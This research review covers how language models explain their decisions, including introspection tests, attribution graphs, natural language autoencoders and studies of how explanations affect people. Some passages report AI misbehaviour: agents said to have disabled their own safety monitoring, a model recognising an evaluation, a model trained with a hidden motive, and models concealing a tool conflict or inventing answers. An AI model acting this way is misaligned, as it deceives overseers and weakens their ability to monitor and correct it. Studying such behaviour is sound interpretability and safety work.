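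The lender would most want the training to carry over to new kinds of influence, because it cannot list every improper one in advance. The evidence that it does carry over is weak. After training only on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints about opinions. Qwen showed no transfer, and training on opinions did not help either model with inserted words. A model that had learned to mention a manager's remark might therefore still omit the applicant's postcode.

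The method has other limits. Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions changed each model's decisions before training began and did not update these records as the model changed. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model's decisions changing to fit the old records more closely. Cheah and colleagues also did not measure whether training made the models worse at the tasks. Training made explanations shorter, which reduces false mentions but may remove context that a person needs.

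### Whether a self-explanation can be introspection

Some researchers think that a language model cannot report the causes of its decisions at all, however good its explanations look. Advait Sarkar made this argument in 2024, and Herrewijnen and colleagues adopt it. A model writes an explanation the same way it writes anything else, by producing text that suits the text before it. This process has no access to information about how the model reached its earlier decision, so the explanation cannot be introspection.

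The first step is true but proves little on its own, since a process that produces text can produce true text. The second step is disputed and seems too strong. Most language models are transformers, which compute each new word partly from their activations at earlier positions. When the lender's model writes the letter, some information about the decision is therefore available from the internal states that led to "Refuse", but only an experiment can show whether the model uses it.

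One way to test this is to look for *privileged access*, which means that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. A model with privileged access should explain itself better than another model can. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is modest evidence for privileged access.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) found a larger advantage after training. In one task, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". An explainer model then had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. In a second task, the explainer had to predict the effect of replacing some of Qwen's activations with those from a different sentence. An explanation counted as exactly right only if both parts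 were correct.

| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% exactly right | 64.0% exactly right |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The untrained model did very badly, even though it was explaining its own decisions. It reported that the hint had mattered in only 8.6% of cases, when the true share was about half. A model may therefore need training to use whatever access it has to its own workings.

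These results are strong evidence that a language model can sometimes learn to describe what influenced its answers. They are weaker evidence of introspection, because the explanations came from a retrained copy of the model, while the model being explained stayed fixed. In a third task, the explainer models described what kinds of text produced particular patterns in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The older Llama 3 8B did this about as well as the trained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, while a model nearly nine times as large did clearly worse. The advantage seems to come from having activations similar to those of the model being explained, which a closely related model also has.

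Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that introspection requires privileged access, but they also require the model to form a representation *about* its internal state. Every computation in a language model uses internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call that introspection. They compare this to programming, where every program uses values in memory but only some programs can also describe them.

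Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In the first, a model saw sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations, and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier that saw only the initial numerical codes for the words did as well or better. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have achieved by always guessing the most common label. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original experiment just by reading the sentences.

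The second kind of experiment used a method from Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. Researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations, then ask the model whether it detects an "injected thought". Claude models had sometimes detected injected thoughts and had rarely reported one when there was none. But a model could get the same result by detecting only that something was unusual.

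Singh and colleagues therefore added a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, yet they often reported an injected thought in the new condition. When given a choice between a manipulated prompt, manipulated activations and neither, they could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models from the original study and conclude only that the existing evidence is insufficient.

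Singh and colleagues' standard also applies to the results from training. A model that correctly predicts its answer without a hint might be answering the question again as though the hint were absent. They make this point about an earlier study of self-prediction, and call such a process privileged access without the second ingredient.

The refused applicant wants to know whether they would have got the loan in another postcode. A model that can reliably predict what it would have decided in that case gives them a true explanation, whether or not it introspects. The argument against introspection therefore shows that a model's statements about itself deserve no special authority and that someone has to test them like any other explanation, but it does not show that they are false.

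### Whether existing tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that the usual tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for these explanations. Their objections about random variation, sensitivity to small changes in wording and the deletion of words appear earlier in this report. They add that asking for an explanation can change a model's decision, so a tester may study a different decision from the one that affected someone. Artificially altered inputs may also contain patterns that a model can exploit to pass the test.

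The study by Mayne and colleagues answers several of these objections, although it came out five months earlier. Its altered cases were real records, so artificial patterns are less of a concern. For Qwen3-32B, explanations removed a similar share of errors under three wordings of the instructions, between 26.3% and 29.9%. Random variation explains only a small part of the errors that remained. For Gemma 3 27B, a perfect predictor could have removed 91.0% of the errors, while the model's explanations removed 34.9%.

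Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss this kind of test separately, because they regard simulatability as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. Their criticism is more persuasive for tests that delete words, and for decisions based on free text, where a tester cannot easily find real cases that differ in one or two respects. The lender could easily find such cases if its applications contained only three facts, but it would struggle if each application came with a personal letter.

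One proposal is to judge self-explanations partly by whether they help people make better decisions, and to treat them as arguments for a person to evaluate. Its proponents also say that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so they still need a way to test faithfulness when someone relies on an explanation to understand what the model did. Such a test matters less when a person has yet to decide. If a model argues that a loan applicant's debt is too high, a loan officer can check that against the file, whatever caused the model to write it. But an applicant whom the model has already refused needs to know whether the debt was the reason.

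## Explanations drawn from a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for the reason in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading an application and writing "Refuse". Unlike a letter written afterwards, the activations were part of the process that produced the decision. But the numbers have no labels, so someone has to interpret them, and the interpretation can be wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two methods for this. One traces the causes of a single output through the model, and the other turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English.

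### Tracing one answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach the correct answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

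Individual units in a language model typically respond to many unrelated things, so looking at them doesn't settle this. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude using 30 million new units, called *features*. Training penalised this network for using many features at once, so only a small fraction are active at any point in a text, and many features each respond to a single recognisable idea. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it. For example, one group of features responded to Texas, and another made naming a capital more likely.

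An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how the active features led to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the strength of the link from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of the connection. If a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a weight of 0.5, the connection contributes 2 to that feature's input. The contributions from a feature's incoming connections add up to its total input, so a researcher can work backwards from the answer, checking where each feature's input came from.

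Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Software removes the features that least influence the answer, which typically cuts the graph to a tenth of its size but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of links remain, so researchers group related features by hand. In the grouped graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin, apparently a memorised shortcut, was also active.

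### Replacing Texas with California

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Claude itself. They first replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found that the active features included a group for California. They then gave Claude the original Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

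This is good evidence because the test could have failed. If the Texas features had not contributed to the answer, replacing them would have left it as "Austin". If they had stood for something else, such as large southern cities, there would have been no reason to expect the capital of California as the new answer. The researchers also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

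Other interventions agreed with the graph. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, while suppressing the features that promote naming a capital made it complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers treat changes in Claude's answers as the most important evidence, because their procedure guaranteed some of the agreement between predicted and measured effects on features.

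The interventions were also fairly forceful. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual value, which it never reaches by itself. They needed larger changes to make Claude name the capital of a place that was not an American state. The experiment therefore shows that the Texas features can determine the answer, but not exactly how much of the ordinary answer came through them rather than the shortcut.

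### What the imitation leaves uncertain

The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a small research model with their largest imitation of those parts. On test passages, the modified model's most likely next word matched the original's only 50% of the time, though the test left out the easiest passages, where the original was more than 80% confident. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly. Nobody can interpret those terms, and matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. For example, the two loan networks described earlier give identical scores, but only one has a unit for the combination of debt and postcode.

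The graph also doesn't explain the behaviour of the model's attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another. The method takes that behaviour as given on each prompt. If a lender's model refused an applicant, the graph might show that information about the postcode reached the decision, but not why the model drew on the postcode more than on the applicant's job.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that this kind of imitation can match a model's behaviour while omitting its intermediate steps. In a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew, the imitation could replace a process of several steps with a sum of single steps. The penalty for using many features encourages this replacement.

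An error of this kind would hide the Texas step rather than create a false one, so it does not undermine the main finding about Dallas. It does cast some doubt on the shortcut, because the apparent memorised link from Dallas to Austin could partly be the two-step process with the Texas step hidden.

### A few hours for each prompt

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the graph for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that annotating the Dallas example by hand took several days. A loan application with a personal letter could run to hundreds of words.

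Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs of a model's internal computation gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even those capture a small fraction of what the model did. A lender therefore could not rely on this method to promise every refused applicant an explanation.

Automation may reduce the labour. *ADAG* (2026) presents software that groups and describes the features without human help. Its developers tested it on questions about state capitals, for which researchers had already worked out the process by hand. The software's groups could therefore be checked against that earlier work, but these questions are about the easiest case available.

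Graphs can still show that a model's explanation of itself is false. Anthropic asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and then explain how it had done so. Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, but the graph showed two parallel processes, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. In another case, Claude reported calculating the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign of this calculation. The addition example is stronger evidence, because a method that captures only part of the computation can easily miss a calculation that took place.

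A lender could test whether the postcode mattered without a graph, by changing the postcode in the application and running the model again. A graph is more useful for causes that nobody can edit in the application. Suppose the model inferred an applicant's ethnicity from their name and street and used that inference in its decision. A researcher who found the feature representing this inference could suppress it, leave the application unchanged and see whether the decision changed.

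### Turning an activation into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study and needs no graph or manual labelling. It works in three steps.

1. Researchers run the original model on a text and record its activation at one position and one layer.
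2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives that activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words).
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have contained much of the information in it. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the two:

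$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(h)}\,\bigl\|h - AR(z)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer $AV$ writes for it, and $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's attempt. The researchers compare this error with $\mathcal{L}_0$, the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation. The *fraction of variance explained* is the share of $\mathcal{L}_0$ that the description removes:

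$$\text{FVE} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_0}$$

If $\mathcal{L}_0$ is 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the fraction is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Unmodified copies of the model could not do this. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read many passages and summarised what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4.

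The two copies were then trained together without summaries. The verbalizer received a higher reward for descriptions that led to closer reconstructions, and the reconstructor's weights were adjusted to reduce its error. The finished versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. An extra penalty therefore keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. The researchers checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

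### Rabbits, Russian and a rigged calculator

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit.

To test whether this state influenced the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference $\Delta$ between the two to Claude's own activation $h$ at the line break:

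$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The researchers count the method as successful only about half the time, because some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description in this test contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made Claude more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number but included a rule that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Claude gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change to the activation. However, Claude's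 preference for even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

The method also helped researchers explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had written anything that pointed to Russia. The user later mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne still produced a reply in Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had a message translated into English but a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

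In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude used it but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. In both cases, the researchers needed evidence from outside the descriptions to support the explanation that the descriptions suggested.

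Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizers' descriptions contained false claims about the text at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For the poem, one description quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring positions were also more reliable.

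These checks cover only claims about the text. Suppose the description of a lender's model includes "the applicant lives in an area with many defaults, and this is the reason for refusing". Anyone can check the claim about the area against the application, but testing whether it was the reason for the refusal requires an experiment.

Natural language autoencoders need less human labour than graphs but a lot of computing power. Training one for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. The verbalizer writes hundreds of words about each position, so reading every position becomes impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Most loan applications would be shorter than that.

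### Identifying a state without explaining it

The most detailed criticism so far is Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). They argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. They compare this to a police line-up, where a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find them without knowing what the suspect did that night.

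In one of their examples, a description contains two claims: that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second claim wouldn't change the score. Replacing it with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed activation. A false claim could therefore score as well as a true one.

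The same could happen with the refused applicant. The phrase "an area with many defaults" might be enough to identify the state. The reconstruction could then be equally good whether the phrase is followed by "this is the reason for refusing" or "this makes no difference to the decision."

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sign that reconstruction favours true claims. When they deleted single claims from the descriptions, removing a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld reply that this is to be expected if the reconstructor responds to how close the words are to the subject rather than whether they are true. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the text, so the experiment tested no claims about what the model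 was doing.

The interventions answer the objection better than the reconstruction scores do. Editing "rabbit" changed the rhyme, and editing "reward" changed the numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept both results but attribute them to a different test, that of changing a state and observing the output, as in the Dallas experiment. They also doubt that the second result reveals a belief about rewards, since editing a representation of the instructions would have the same effect. This doubt matters less to someone affected by a decision, because if changing a state reverses the decision, the state influenced it, whatever it represents.

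The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use descriptions to generate hypotheses and confirm them by other means, and Šekrst and Geld credit them for this. They still disagree about cases in which there is no other way to confirm a hypothesis. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, descriptions suggested that Claude recognised the situation as a test, although Claude never wrote this.

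Nobody can check such a finding directly. The researchers found that making prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and that pushing Claude's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested moved it in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only detected artificial-looking prompts would have produced the same results.

In one experiment, researchers knew the correct answer because they had trained a version of Claude with a hidden motive. An AI auditor had to identify the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. So the autoencoder's descriptions can contain true information about a motive that a model conceals. But the auditor usually failed even with them, and researchers studying an ordinary model have no known answer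 to check the descriptions against.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a remedy that uses existing tools. A researcher edits the part of a description about what a state does and reruns the reconstruction. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is no evidence for that part, and the reader should treat it as unverified. If the reconstruction changes, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. A lender could edit "many defaults" to "few defaults" in this way and check whether its model then approves the loan.

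### Tests with known answers

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and built tests in which the right answer is known from the model's behaviour. Mossing also helped develop the original method.

Their first test used the black squares described earlier as misleading hints, with the last square always beside a wrong option. The hint had influenced Qwen if Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly once the square was removed, and had not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer both times. A second model read the verbalizer's description of Qwen's activation at the last square and estimated how likely the hint was to have mattered.

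The new test was harder than a similar one used by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which only required the description to convey whether the squares marked correct answers, a fact about the text. The new test required information about what Qwen would have done without the hint. Scores rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training and then stayed flat. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method clearly improved them.

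Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Adam Karvonen and co-authors, which tested how well several activation-based methods help to predict whether editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None, including natural language autoencoders, did better than reading the transcript alone. One possible reason is that an activation contains little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This is a serious limitation for explaining decisions, because answering a question such as "Would I have got the loan in another postcode?" requires this kind of prediction. Running the model again with the postcode changed remains the better way to answer it.

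Descriptions of Qwen's activations revealed some things that Qwen could not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to guess when someone had written a passage of prose, how old a blogger was, or what an essay writer's native language was. Under almost every wording of the request, Qwen guessed better from the descriptions than from the text itself.

In another test, Qwen had to look up facts with a broken tool, and the researchers kept the cases in which it invented an answer without admitting it. Some descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of honest transcripts caused false alarms. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the method.

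Longer training sometimes made the descriptions less useful. Scores for dating historical passages and for identifying the technique Qwen had used to solve a maths problem rose at first and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced information that would help an auditor with information more useful for rebuilding the activation. This directly supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, because the descriptions improved by the measure used in training but became worse accounts of what the model was doing.

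False claims proved easier to reduce. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them. The improvement therefore applies to claims about the text, which a reader could already check, and may not make claims about the model's reasons any more accurate.

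### Asking questions about an activation

Training determines what a natural language autoencoder describes, and this may not include what an investigator wants to know. An *activation oracle* instead answers a question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on examples whose answers they already know, for instance because they told the original model what to talk about.

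Being able to ask an oracle questions makes it more convenient, but each question also gives it a clue. If someone asks whether a model took the user to be Russian, the oracle may give a plausible answer without using the activation. A description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording a question changed oracles' scores by up to about 10%. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers had trained their oracles on a single narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

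Oracles and natural language autoencoders usually start as copies of the model they read. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows that one model can also read the activations of a different model. A small network called an adapter converts the other model's activations into a form the reading model can use. The researchers then ask the reading model questions about the original text, which it is not given.

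Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.421 on a measure of similarity to the correct answer when it read its own activations to recover facts from texts it had processed. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.402 when it read Llama's activations, so a different model can be nearly as good at this task once it has an adapter. By contrast, in the experiments with models trained to describe their own computations, those models did clearly better than other models, but the other models had no adapter and had to predict behaviour instead of recovering facts.

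If lenders supplied their models' activations, a regulator could in principle use this method to examine many of those models with one reader that it controls. But the texts in the experiments had at most 64 tokens, shorter than almost any loan application. The researchers also describe the result as a readout of what an activation contains, not as a causal explanation. An oracle might correctly report that the postcode is in the activation behind a refusal even if the postcode had no effect on the decision.

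### From causes to reasons

If all these difficulties disappeared and a researcher could show that a feature for high-default postcodes caused the fictional lender's refusal, this would be strong evidence that the lender broke its own policy. But the policy is not in the model, so an accurate description of the model's internal state, or of some of the causes of its output, does not by itself establish whether the decision was right.

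People can also judge an action before they can explain it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for why its agents had weakened its safety monitoring but planned stricter safety requirements anyway, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts*.

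## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation might help the person who reads it predict what the model will do in other cases, notice its mistakes or contest its decision. Even a faithful explanation can do none of these and only make the decision feel fair.

Suppose the fictional lender sends the refused applicant a considerate letter saying that their debt is high and that the lender holds everyone to the same standards. The letter doesn't mention that their postcode also affected the decision. The applicant is disappointed but accepts the refusal as fair. They wrongly expect the lender to refuse a friend with the same income and debt in another postcode. They won't find out if the lender has the wrong postcode on file for them, and they have no reason to ask whether its policy allows it to use postcodes. Naming the postcode would help with all three problems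 but would probably make the refusal feel less fair, so a researcher who only asked people how satisfied they were would prefer the less useful letter.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI for any that had tested their methods on people. They found 126, or 0.7%. Ashley Suh, one of the researchers, said the team had expected 30% or 40%.

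The team used keyword searches to find papers that made claims about people, then read those by hand, so it may have missed some. But of roughly 1,000 papers that never mentioned people, fewer than a dozen offered any validation, so the true share is probably very small. Even among papers that claimed people could interpret their methods, about half included no test of that claim.

### Following advice and checking it

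In most experiments with people, a participant sees a case and an AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and makes the final decision. An influential early study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used three datasets and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's accuracy, but explanations didn't improve it further. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

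Earlier studies had found that explanations helped, but only where the AI was more accurate than both the person and the two together. A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the AI is right a fraction $a$ of the time. A person accepts a fraction $r$ of its correct answers and $w$ of its wrong ones, so

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

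If an explanation is merely persuasive, it raises $r$ and $w$ by the same amount $d$, and accuracy changes by

$$d\,(2a - 1)$$

If an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 8 points when the AI is right 90% of the time, even though the explanation contained no information about which answers were wrong. Their accuracy doesn't change if the AI is right only half the time. An explanation helps people catch errors only if it widens the gap between $r$, the rate at which they accept right answers, and $w$, the rate at which they accept wrong ones.

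For their meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same team, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

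In the 2026 analysis, gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations from the AI. This favours explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it does not establish causes. Gains were also larger where the AI was better than the person, and in those cases simply persuading people to follow the AI would raise accuracy.

### Advice with a persuasive rationale

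In September 2026, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported on research in which rationales written by a language model made people more obedient to an AI without improving their decisions. The study behind the report is a field experiment that Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) described in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*

The experiment took place at MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 volunteers from its community screened 48 real entries to a global health contest. They worked without AI, with only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale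 made no significant difference. Experts were as susceptible as volunteers.

The newest summary of the results is an abstract for a November 2026 talk hosted by TECHNIS, an innovation research group. It reports that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions, as judged against an independent panel of experts, but recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more entries that the panel would have passed. They also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong.

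An earlier conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reported that screeners did better with either kind of AI help than with none. The two versions differ on whether recommendations with rationales are better than no AI, but in both, adding rationales did not improve decisions. If loan officers behave similarly, a well-written case for refusal would lead them to turn down more people who should have got the loan.

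A preregistered experiment on more routine predictions had a similar result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

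The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, at least partly because they accepted more wrong predictions. Extreme persuasion didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, but it slowed them down.

People like these explanations, however. Truss and Schmitt (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people the charts that explanation methods produce, with and without a language model's description. On five-point scales, the descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 and of their trust by 0.26. The gain was largest for people least experienced with such charts. These ratings reflect how well people felt they understood, and the experiments on advice show that more trust does not necessarily lead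 to better decisions.

Explanations may be too persuasive in medicine as well. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople looked at medical images. It suggests that adding explanations to an AI's recommendation may sometimes do more harm than good.

### What helped people catch errors

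In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people who had finished high school to judge a language model's answers to very hard science and maths problems, which they mostly could not solve themselves. Each person saw eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Four of the eight were wrong, so persuasion alone could not raise accuracy. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table gives the results, with the share of wrong answers accepted calculated from the paper's other figures.

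| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument that it was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because people who saw the full reasoning judged just as accurately. The two groups made different kinds of mistakes, and those who saw the two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong answers. That is preferable when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. With about 200 judgments per group, chance could easily account for a six-point difference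 in accuracy, so the result needs repeating with more people.

Other experiments have found clearer benefits. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts looked for defects in 200 pictures of electronic products. Those who saw explanations of the AI's output identified defective products more precisely than those who saw the output alone, and they took no longer. Inspectors can usually look for a defect in the picture themselves, so participants could check the AI's output. However, the AI alone found 92.9% of defects, so some of the benefit could have come from people deferring to it more.

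*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that 20 volunteers were 28.97% more accurate at judging trustworthiness, and 24.73% more confident, when they had a language model's explanations. The sample is very small, and if the model was usually right, the volunteers could have become more accurate just by following it.

People may also learn over time when to believe an AI, provided they find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. They compared people working with AI against either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

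| Experiments with explanations | Number of results | Difference from the better of the two alone, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answers | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| People did not | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Without explanations, telling people the correct answers made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. No study had varied this feedback deliberately, so something else about those experiments might account for the difference. Feedback is also not sufficient, since explanations still didn't help when Marusich and colleagues told people after each of 20 decisions whether they had been right. A reader can do little to check a claim that a student with few absences will probably pass.

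The more successful explanations mostly gave people something to check or a reason to doubt the answer. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and co-authors in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Existing knowledge seems to help too. In Palod and colleagues' own experiment, the model's reasoning was most useful to people familiar with a problem, while two-sided arguments were most useful to people who could not solve it.

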